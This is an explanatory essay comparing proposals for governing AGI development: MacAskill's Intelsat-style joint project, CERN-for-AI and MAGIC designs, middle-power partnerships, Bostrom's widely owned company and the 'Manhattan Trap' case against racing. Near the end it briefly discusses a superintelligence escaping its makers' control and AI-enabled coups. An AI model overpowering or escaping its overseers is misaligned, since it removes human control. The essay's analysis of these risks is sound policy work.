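MacAskill's January 2026 design, "Intelsat for AGI", has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is not a founder, despite being home to the chipmaker TSMC, because including it would make China less likely to join later. China, Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"), other countries and very large companies could buy shares as ordinary members.

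The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, and 23% would be sold in stages to new members. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in a training run, which the project could change. Members could still train a model above that limit if the project approved and could verify that they were not giving it the ability to automate AI research. A company might get permission to build a large model for weather forecasting or medicine, for example.

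Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The major decisions include which company gets the contract, what limits to place on the AI's values, when to release a model or its weights, whom to exclude, and how to amend the treaty. Forethought describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. The arrangement would be temporary, as in 1964, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

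If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% (52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight), just above the 66.7% needed for a two-thirds vote. If one of those eight with an average stake (a little under 2%) objected, the remaining founders would have about 65% and would need votes from newer members. The United States alone would be almost 15 points short, so it would depend on its partners slightly more than it did under Intelsat's 12.5% rule.

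But companies' shares carry no vote. If the two-thirds refers to the votes that members can cast, every share a company buys gives the American votes more weight. The United States would reach two-thirds by itself once companies held 22 of the 23 points on sale, because its 52 points would be two-thirds of the remaining 78. The 10% reserve may carry no vote either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and the countries receiving the reserve need not be members. In that case, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies held only 12 points.

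| Who holds the 23% on sale | US share of votes if the 10% reserve votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The project would start in the position shown in the last row, because it would sell these shares gradually. On this reading, the United States alone would hold two-thirds of the votes at first. The treaty could instead require two-thirds of all equity, including shares that cannot vote. Non-voting shares would then make the threshold harder to reach. If companies bought the whole 23% and the reserve had no vote, the founders would have to agree almost unanimously. The draft uses the term "vote share", which favours the first reading but does not settle the question.

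The requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree is therefore the real check on American power. The United States would need five of its eight partners, however small their stakes, and any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block it. MacAskill includes this rule in describing the design, but his draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of vote share. Under that draft, the United States could probably take every major decision alone in the early years, including amending the treaty. Intelsat's formula prevented this by requiring 12.5% from other members on top of the American votes. MacAskill would also give the founders kill switches and separate pieces of the encrypted model weights, in case votes were not enough.

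### An allied partnership, a CERN for AI, and MAGIC

Other designs share control more widely than MacAskill's, or hardly share it at all. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes the American-led partnership of allies and companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He expects Washington to inform and consult its allies but make the decisions itself, because requiring consensus or giving members equal votes would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which allies paid to join at one of three levels that determined how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and grow if that went well. It would absorb rival projects by getting priority access to the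 newest chips, without a legal ban on training elsewhere.

Belfield ranks his partnership against a private project and a purely national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements. Without votes, the allies' main leverage over the United States would be the threat to leave, which would be strong while the project still needed their chips and money but much weaker once it had AGI. Joint ownership is supposed to prevent this loss of leverage.

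The phrase "CERN for AI" refers to the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members share the cost of accelerators that few of them could afford alone. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked at OpenAI, defines a "CERN for AI" as pooling many countries' and companies' resources in one civilian project that builds AI safely and in the global interest. He would start with a small coalition, whose members would first build chips and data centres secure enough that not even a state could steal the model weights. They would then work on safety and agree on a plan for going beyond human-level AI. They would build such systems only after that, and would distribute smaller models derived from them around the world.

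Brundage argues that everyone on Earth bears the risk of superhuman AI and so deserves some compensation for it. He adds that the world's best security engineer and best safety engineer each help only one project at present, and perhaps not the most advanced one. He admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", since nobody has worked out in detail why companies and governments would take part. The name "CERN for AI" also covers quite different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a CERN-like body that would do only safety research, and European governments have discussed versions of their own. Belfield doubts the analogy with CERN altogether, because particle physics has little military value and AI has a great deal.

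*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), makes the most far-reaching proposal. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world with the legal right to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. That is a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and, by Belfield's figures, a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Scientists would work in a single, extremely secure facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. They would first try to match existing models with designs that they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. The early products would be scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with every member.

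MAGIC could include both the United States and China from the beginning, though neither MacAskill nor Belfield thinks this is realistic. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They recognise that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, and suggest that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. That would be sensible, but most members would then have to trust the few doing the research, much as they would have to trust a single nation.

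### Why the United States might agree

A joint project would give the leading nation less control, so that nation would need reasons to accept one. The simplest is that other nations would share the cost. If the project had to raise $1 trillion and gave away the 10% reserve, the United States would pay about $580 billion and the other founders about $170 billion in total, or some $21 billion each on average. Japan and Germany could afford that far more easily than New Zealand could. Belfield adds that several governments borrowing moderate amounts might get better terms than one government borrowing an enormous amount.

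The allies also have resources that money cannot quickly replace. They could promise the project the first chips off the production line and refuse to supply its rivals. Shared ownership might also attract foreign researchers who would not join a purely American project.

If persuasion failed, the allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. MacAskill concedes that such threats are very unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that superintelligence is near and that they could lose everything. That belief might also weaken his case, because an American government that expected superintelligence within two years would want its allies' help more but would also value sole control more. The allies' threats are also weaker because, as Belfield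 points out, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China.

A joint project might also frighten rivals less. China would fear, among other things, that an American president might secretly order a surprise attack. Belfield argues that such an attack would be hard to plan inside a project full of allies and companies, and that the project could show Beijing parts of its risk assessments and training schedules. This would reassure China most if the allies had to approve dangerous uses of the AI, and less if they only received reports. But China might see an alliance that included most of the world's advanced chip suppliers as a greater threat than the United States alone.

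### Speed, secrets and the people left out

Committees are slow, and Forethought lists falling behind competitors and incompetence among the dangers of an international project. In response, MacAskill proposes starting with few members, leaving the contentious terms for later, and letting the United States decide ordinary matters alone. Intelsat shows that this can work, up to a point. Its interim agreements were signed two years after Congress passed the satellite law, and the later talks on permanent terms took four years. Two years is quick for a treaty but slow for a race where the lead may be a few months, so governments would have to begin negotiating well before they were sure they needed the project. Ho and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for international AI standards, where a small group of leading states may have to deal with urgent risks first and bring in others later.

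More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. Belfield discusses the example that worries American officials most, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield points out that several Americans spied on the project too, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. The partnership he proposes would keep its computers in the United States, under American guards and security rules. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) instead uses the laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses as a model for running a shared facility.

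According to a reply to a reader's comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, countries that own part of the joint project have less reason to build frontier AI of their own or to publish the weights, so there may be fewer places from which the technology can leak. This is plausible if the members actually stop their own projects, but secrecy and shared control would still conflict. Belfield's arrangement is easier to guard because everything is in one country, but that country could also seize it more easily. MacAskill would put half of the computers in other founding countries, which gives the partners some physical control but also creates more sites for thieves to target.

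The hardest objection to answer is that most of humanity would have no say. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most people. He argues that the United States would not accept less influence than he gives it, and that the realistic alternative is one nation deciding everything. Other countries could buy shares, and those that kept the rules would receive benefits without joining. But only countries that supplied more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the governing board. If the project raised $1 trillion, a seat would cost over $10 billion, which few poor countries could afford. India and Brazil might well pay that, but most African countries would have no seat.

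A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill rejects it as less feasible, more open to deadlock in the Security Council, and likely to require larger concessions to authoritarian governments. Those are reasonable grounds for starting with a smaller group, but they do not explain why the poorer countries should accept that group's decisions, particularly if the permanent terms are never agreed.

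### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill supports his plan only tentatively, and Forethought does not plan to pursue this research for now. He worries about how unusual such an institution would be, about bad decisions and bureaucracy, and about concentrating power in one project when well-regulated companies might develop AGI instead.

In footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his note, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress only modestly, and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what its users intend. A modest acceleration would make it unlikely that any project gets so far ahead that its board governs the world, and would give other countries more time to bargain. If companies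 do make AI follow its users' intentions, a monopoly would add less to safety while still putting the most powerful AI under a single management. He still wants someone to work out the details in advance, in case a sudden shock makes governments willing to set up a joint project in a hurry.

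## The case for middle powers building their own

MacAskill's joint project depends on the United States agreeing to share control. If it refuses, most of the countries he would invite as founders could still pool their resources and build frontier AI without it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. One of its 29 authors is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. The paper addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several EU members fit the description.

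These countries would find it easier than a superpower to convince others that they are peaceful, since nobody expects Canada or the Netherlands to conquer the world. But Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the benefits of their plan, and many of the likely members are American allies, so officials in Beijing might see the project as a second American one.

The Blueprint argues that the bridge powers must choose between dependency and weakness. If a country relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier or its government could copy sensitive data, worsen the terms of trade, withhold the best models or cut off access altogether. The models would also carry the supplier's values. A country that uses little foreign AI would fall behind in productivity, science and military strength, and the gap could widen quickly once AI speeds up its own development. Seven months after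 the Blueprint appeared, the US government demonstrated the risk of dependency by cutting off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

For now the choice is less stark, because several American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI, and a country can use a foreign model for office work while keeping it out of its tax system. Abecassis and colleagues point out that dependency matters most in public services, because citizens cannot switch tax authorities the way a company can switch suppliers. The danger would grow if a single national project replaced the competing companies, as an Apollo-style AI project might.

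### Four ways to get frontier AI

Abecassis and colleagues compare four strategies for a bridge power.

| Strategy | Near the frontier? | In control? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed foreign models | Yes, but several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Yes, at first |
| Run open-weight models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Support a national champion | Behind, because each country works alone | Partly, perhaps with foreign owners | Expensive for each country |
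| Join a multinational partnership | "Achievable" | Yes, jointly with other members | Yes, by sharing the cost |

The partnership rates well in every column, but its ratings are predictions because no country has tried it, while the other three strategies have all been tried. The strongest alternative is to use open-weight models, which cost almost nothing to obtain. But Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

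### Pooling computers, researchers and data

The economic argument for a partnership is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. If ten countries equally split a training run that costs $6.6 billion, the Blueprint's projection for the largest run in 2028, each pays $660 million and then pays only for the computing its own people use. Each country can also run the model at home, where no other member can switch it off.

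The argument about talent rests on a count by Abecassis and colleagues, in which 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They took the names from Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning". The count includes a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, an American who works in Toronto, and people from countries that might never join the partnership. Citations also favour older academics over the engineers who know how to run a training job on 100,000 chips.

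The number therefore shows how many leading researchers have some tie to another country, which is weak evidence of how many would move. Abecassis and colleagues think that good pay, large computers and an ethical mission would "call home" many of them. They also note that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite having plenty of chips and data. That supports their view that talent matters, but it is also discouraging, because Meta could offer far more money than most governments.

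The case for pooling data is more modest. Most training data is already public, and the expensive part is paying experts to label examples and correct answers. A partnership could pay for that work once and share the results, and some members' companies might contribute their own data.

### Seven percent of the American total

According to the Blueprint, the United States had 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025 and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had a combined 79,000, about 7% of the American total and a third of the Chinese one. A wide partnership could pool more, since this figure leaves out South Korea and most of the EU.

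All three figures are also far too low. They come from a dataset, since retired, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI clusters by computing power. It includes less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself, and its coverage of Chinese companies is particularly poor. However, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* describes the overall distribution as broadly representative.

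Newer estimates are more than ten times larger. The world had over 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has about 5 million, nearly five times the Blueprint's figure for the whole United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million for China but warns that the true number could be quite different.

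The ratio has held up much better than the totals. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving 18% for everyone else, including the Gulf states and Southeast Asia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, assumes Europe has roughly 5% of the world total. Five percent is again about 7% of the American share, though for a different group of countries.

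Five percent of 15 million H100 equivalents is 750,000, which would be enough for several clusters like the 100,000-chip one that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024. But governments mostly cannot get hold of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, some of which is in European data centres. Governments control much less. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany and one of Europe's largest, has 24,000 AI chips.

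### The price of keeping up

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading AI cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. They assume that the cost will keep growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, as it has since 2019, and they repeat Epoch's warning that the method behind such figures has significant limitations. The projection covers building one cluster, and a leading company may build several.

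The starting point was probably too low. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the hardware cost of the leading system in March 2025 at $7 billion. At the same growth rate, the leading cluster would cost about $48 billion in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that others expect higher costs: Belfield's range for that year is $10–100 billion, and Aschenbrenner forecasts hundreds of billions.

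The $20.6 billion is also small compared with current spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend that much about every ten days in 2026. A partnership that built one cluster would be competing with companies that keep building more.

The bridge powers could afford to spend much more. Apollo cost a little over 0.2% of US GDP in an average year. The same share of the EU's roughly €18 trillion economy would be about €36 billion a year, and Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could together add about half that amount.

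Middle powers would have to keep spending, however. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at that rate, a partnership that bought 7% of it and then stopped would have about 1% two years later. To keep its share, the partnership would soon need parliaments to approve a bigger purchase than the first.

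### A European CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has described in some detail what a European project would need. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose an institute with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on no more than five sites. They thought this would make it competitive with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two AI processors. If each processor counts as 2.5 H100s, the institute would have about a million H100 equivalents, or a fifth of Google's present total.

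They estimate the cost at €31.5 billion over three years. The superchips account for €13 billion, buildings and cooling for €6.5 billion, and the equipment that connects the chips for €5 billion. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. Energy and other running costs make up the rest. If the EU spent the same share of its GDP on AI as the United States spent on Apollo, it could pay for the whole three-year plan every year.

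In their plan, Juijn and colleagues warn against the EU's tendency to divide money among its member states. Every member state would like some of the chips, but chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so scattering them across the continent would slow the work badly. They cite an existing programme in which 16 member states hope to train language models in their own languages. They think its budget of less than €100 million, divided sixteen ways, is far too small to produce anything competitive.

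They also advise the institute to fund between three and ten lines of research that companies neglect, all aimed at AI that people can trust. Examples include systems with mathematical proofs of safety and tools for finding out what happens inside a model. They advise against using the American companies' own method to compete with them, because those companies have years of unpublished know-how and better infrastructure.

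Juijn and colleagues recommend a different method but also ask for 200,000 chips, which are most obviously useful for the current one. They argue that whichever method works will probably need a great deal of computing, and that Europe could rent the chips out if the research failed. Renting would recover some of the money, but Europe would still be buying its frontier AI from abroad.

### What governments have funded

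By December 2026 no group of middle powers had agreed to build a frontier model on this scale. The EU's largest commitment is to data centres. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced €20 billion for four large AI computing centres on a "CERN-like model", as The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* reported. The Blueprint relied on five such "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips by 2027.

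The final terms are less generous and the schedule is later. There will be up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. StartupCafe's *7 gigafabrici de inteligență artificială (AI) vor fi înființate în Europa* adds that the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. Applications closed on 12 November 2026. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027 and expects construction to begin later that year, so the sites will probably open in 2028. The largest must eventually have at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful "AI factory" (the EU's name for a public AI computing centre). If that factory is Jupiter, the minimum is 96,000 chips.

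A joint project could use these sites, but they are not a joint project themselves. Private companies will lead them, and the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* says they are meant to give researchers, companies and public bodies access to computing power.

The EU has also commissioned an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters (weights) in all 24 official EU languages. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build it (Pala 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it would show that Europe "can match the best".

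The computing budget makes that unlikely. EUROPA gets up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for one year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. Those supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, by Juijn and colleagues' count, and Jupiter has since added 24,000, so EUROPA's share is at most about 1,400 chips. Even if all of them were as good as H100s and ran efficiently all year, they would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Better training methods should make EUROPA's model considerably stronger than GPT-4, but it would still be far behind the frontier.

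The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026 and that other states can join. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that it should have more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to 11,400 chips running day and night, or about 3% of the processors in the CFG plan.

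The laboratory is due to start in 2027 and will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science. This follows CFG's advice to avoid the American companies' method, though on a much smaller scale. According to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*, von der Leyen said at the launch summit that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest. AMD, an American chip company, is one of the laboratory's two main private partners.

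Outside the EU, middle powers have mostly funded national efforts. In 2024, Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national model, and Britain created a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. Some companies have also pooled their resources. According to aicentral, the Canadian developer Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026. The purchase created a larger company but ended the independence of one of Europe's two most prominent private AI developers, the other being France's Mistral.

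### Arriving second

The main objection to all these plans is that the middle powers would be behind the leader. If developers quadruple their largest training runs every year, a partnership with 7% of the leader's compute would be nearly two years behind. The estimate is crude because compute is only part of what makes a model good. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less. But if the partnership did lag by two years, its models would be worse than the open-weight models its members can already download for free.

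Middle powers can benefit from building their own AI even if the leading nation's is better. Suppose a member of a partnership of middle powers would gain $10 billion a year from the leading nation's AI and $7 billion from the partnership's, before paying for either. If the leading nation were the only supplier, it could demand almost $10 billion a year, in money or political favours, before the member did better by refusing. If the partnership supplied its AI at cost, and that cost was negligible, the limit would fall to $3 billion. The member would benefit even if it never switched to the partnership's AI. Countries outside the partnership would benefit too, provided it was willing to sell to them.

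Europe's experience with rockets shows how middle powers can build their own technology. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. This condition strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Ariane was far less powerful than the rocket that had already taken Americans to the Moon, but it was good enough to launch satellites, and in 1983 it launched one for Intelsat.

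How good a second supplier has to be depends on the job. A year-old model could probably run a hospital's appointments or help a ministry draft its budget, but it might be useless for defending a power grid against the newest model. If AGI led to superintelligence within months, a one-year lag could leave the partnership with almost nothing to offer, since the leader's AI, unlike the rockets Ariane competed with, would be improving itself in the meantime.

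The supplier would also need to be independent, and Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that their plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them sold by American companies. Washington could block those sales or attach conditions, as it did when it offered to help Europe with rockets in the 1960s. The middle powers could threaten to withhold Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean memory chips, which American companies need. The risk of serious damage to both sides may be enough to keep chips available, but the middle powers would still not be fully independent.

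Other countries would also need a reason to trust the new supplier more than the old one. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of states with different interests would find it hard to agree to cut anyone off. That is plausible for a dispute that concerns only one member, but less so for a country such as Iran or Russia, on which most of the likely members already agree. Under their plan, members would be guaranteed cheap access, while outsiders would get access only if the members chose to sell it. The new European laboratory has not yet decided how it will license its models.

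### One more competitor

A middle-power project could make the race to build AGI more dangerous. In some formal models of such races, adding competitors leads everyone to take more risks. The project would also give thieves another place to steal model weights from, and its staff would be under pressure to catch up.

The closer the project came to the front, the more it would add to the race. A project two years behind would hardly affect the leading nation's decision about a three-month safety pause, because other American and Chinese developers would be much closer, but a project two months behind might well affect it. The closer project would also be more useful as a second supplier, so making the plan more worthwhile would also make it more dangerous.

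Two things might reduce the problem. First, the partnership might slow the leaders a little as it caught up, because it would buy chips they could otherwise have bought, as long as chips are scarce, and draw researchers from California back to Montreal or Paris. Second, it could promise never to train a system more capable than the best one already in use. That would give other countries most of the bargaining power of a second supplier without pushing the frontier forward, although the leader would still find it harder to stop advancing. Abecassis and colleagues do not propose such a limit, and hope that the partnership might "even surpass" the frontier.

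## The case against any state project

A partnership of middle powers would add another government-backed project to the race, and some critics think there should be none. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to companies whose shares anyone in the world could buy. Other critics object to anyone trying to be first, because they expect the attempt to cause the wars and accidents that its supporters hope to prevent.

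### A company that the whole world can own

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) starts from today's arrangement, in which companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them. Bostrom would open those companies to investors everywhere, including the governments and citizens of rival states, and make it as hard as possible for the host government to seize them. His main example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", in which any one foreign country could own perhaps 20%. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, or to a few founding parties.

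Bostrom prefers a widely owned company to a new international body because company law and property rights are long established. A treaty would take years to negotiate, and he doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets. Private investors could also fund the company, as they already fund frontier AI companies. Wide ownership would give rich and powerful people in many countries a personal reason to protect it. For example, a Chinese official with shares in AGI Corp would lose money if China sabotaged it.

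But a shareholder has no right to use what the company makes. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a foreigner with a stake in Anthropic kept a claim on its profits but lost the use of two of its most capable models. Bostrom accepts that Washington might restrict sales for military reasons, and that China might therefore continue its own projects however many shares it held. He expects foreign ownership to make those projects only a little less urgent, so it would contribute only modestly to peace.

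### The inequality argument

Bostrom also argues that world share ownership would be fairer than a national project, and he supports this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The coefficient is based on a curve showing what share of the total the poorest 10% of people hold together, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If everyone has the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the shares, the further the curve sags below that line. The coefficient is the area between the line and the curve, divided by the whole area under the line. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

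Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned an AGI project in equal parts and nobody else owned any of it, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. For world share ownership, Bostrom suggests 0.90 to 0.92. This is an educated guess, which he makes by taking the coefficient for all wealth, 0.89, and raising it slightly because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. On these figures, ownership of the company would be slightly more equal than ownership of the national project.

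When there are only two groups and everyone within a group gets the same, the coefficient equals the poorer group's share of the people minus its share of the gains. Non-Americans are 95.8% of the people and get nothing, so the national figure is 0.958. If the United States split 5% of the gains equally among everyone on Earth, non-Americans would receive 95.8% of that 5%, or 4.8% of the total, and the coefficient would fall to 0.91. Giving away between 4% and 6% would match Bostrom's whole range for share ownership, so his comparison depends on the state sharing nothing.

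The company could give some of its gains away too, and would then stay ahead of a state that gave the same percentage.

| Part of the gains given equally to everyone on Earth | Project owned equally by Americans | World share ownership |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.90–0.92 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.81–0.83 |

So it matters whether a state or a company would give more. Bostrom hopes that charities with a duty to all of humanity would own a significant part of the company. A state project could make its gift a legal requirement, as MacAskill proposes for the 10% that his joint project would reserve for countries that follow its rules. Either arrangement might fail, but each would change the coefficient more than the choice between a state and a company does.

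The coefficient also gives little information about the poorest people. If AGI earned $10 trillion a year, a 5% gift would come to about $60 for every person on Earth. Someone with no shares would get nothing directly from AGI Corp, although they might benefit from cheaper products or taxes on its profits. Bostrom expects those taxes to spread the gains further but concedes that most of the revenue would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

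Bostrom applies his comparison to influence as well as money, but his own share classes weaken his argument about influence. Suppose 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, 9% carried 10 votes, and the remaining 90% carried one. The top 1% would have about 85% of the votes, and the ordinary shares open to everyone would have less than 8%. He offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would like voting rights to be widely spread, but a host government that cared about security would probably insist on something similar.

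### One company or several

Supporters of a state project reply that companies race too. Bostrom admits that close competition leaves less room for a pause, and he takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Under his model, the present race would continue if there were several. If there were only one, the government would have to help create it, for instance by subsidising it, letting it buy its competitors and keeping advanced chips from them. That company would be much like the main contractor in an Apollo-style project, but with foreign shareholders.

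A leading nation could therefore adopt part of Bostrom's plan and give the work to a company whose shares foreigners can buy. His objections are strongest against a government takeover of the companies, which would shut out every foreign owner and leave one authority in charge. He wants a company and a government to each have a veto. He would even consider giving foreign countries a technical means of shutting down the data centres.

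### The Manhattan Trap

Bostrom worries mainly about who would own AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that no state should race to build superintelligence, and it starts from the assumptions of people who want to race.

They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. A government that doubted either condition would have much less reason to race. Chessen and Martell, for example, reject the idea of a decisive weapon, but they then lose the strongest argument for building superintelligence first.

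If both assumptions are true, an American project threatens the survival of China and Russia, and either might attack its data centres before the project is finished. A cyberattack or a limited missile strike could seem less dangerous to them than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid this risk. China might not realise what is at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but something so large would be almost impossible to hide. Or China might believe that it could win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

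Theft makes the problem worse. If spies can steal the weights, the leader's rivals will keep pace with it, and if they cannot, those rivals have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on this work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The leading nation's peaceful intentions would not protect it, because the argument depends on what its rivals fear. An Apollo-style project also gives up secrecy from the start, so Beijing could follow its progress. That might reassure Beijing while the project was far from its goal and alarm it once the project was close.

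Katzke and Futerman see two dangers even if nobody attacks. The first is that people could lose control of a superintelligence. They take no position on how likely this is, but a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, and the sudden leap in ability that gives it this power would leave little time to test it. The second danger is a coup, which would be much easier because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. The public oversight of an Apollo-style project would help guard against a coup, provided Congress could still enforce its decisions once the system existed.

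### When holding back is rational

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which a state would race only if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People who favour racing often describe the situation instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

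With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other state will also hold back is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis still holds if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, but the states would then need far more trust. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would have to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. At 9.9, it would have to be more than 90% confident.

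Another of their examples shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10% risk of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. If inspections could cut the 20% to 5%, they would not build it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful at present, because the companies that train frontier models also sell them to the public.

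### Against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the claim, made by some supporters of racing, that speed helps alignment by giving researchers powerful models to study and to help with their work. They call an AI "aligned" if it acts as its makers or users intend. They argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Much alignment research also tests whether a model is dangerous, and a bad result is of little use to a project that cannot risk stopping.

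Even perfect alignment would not prevent a war or a coup. Competition could still push people to hand more and more decisions to machines until they no longer controlled the result. Laws and treaties that address these problems take time, however fast the research goes.

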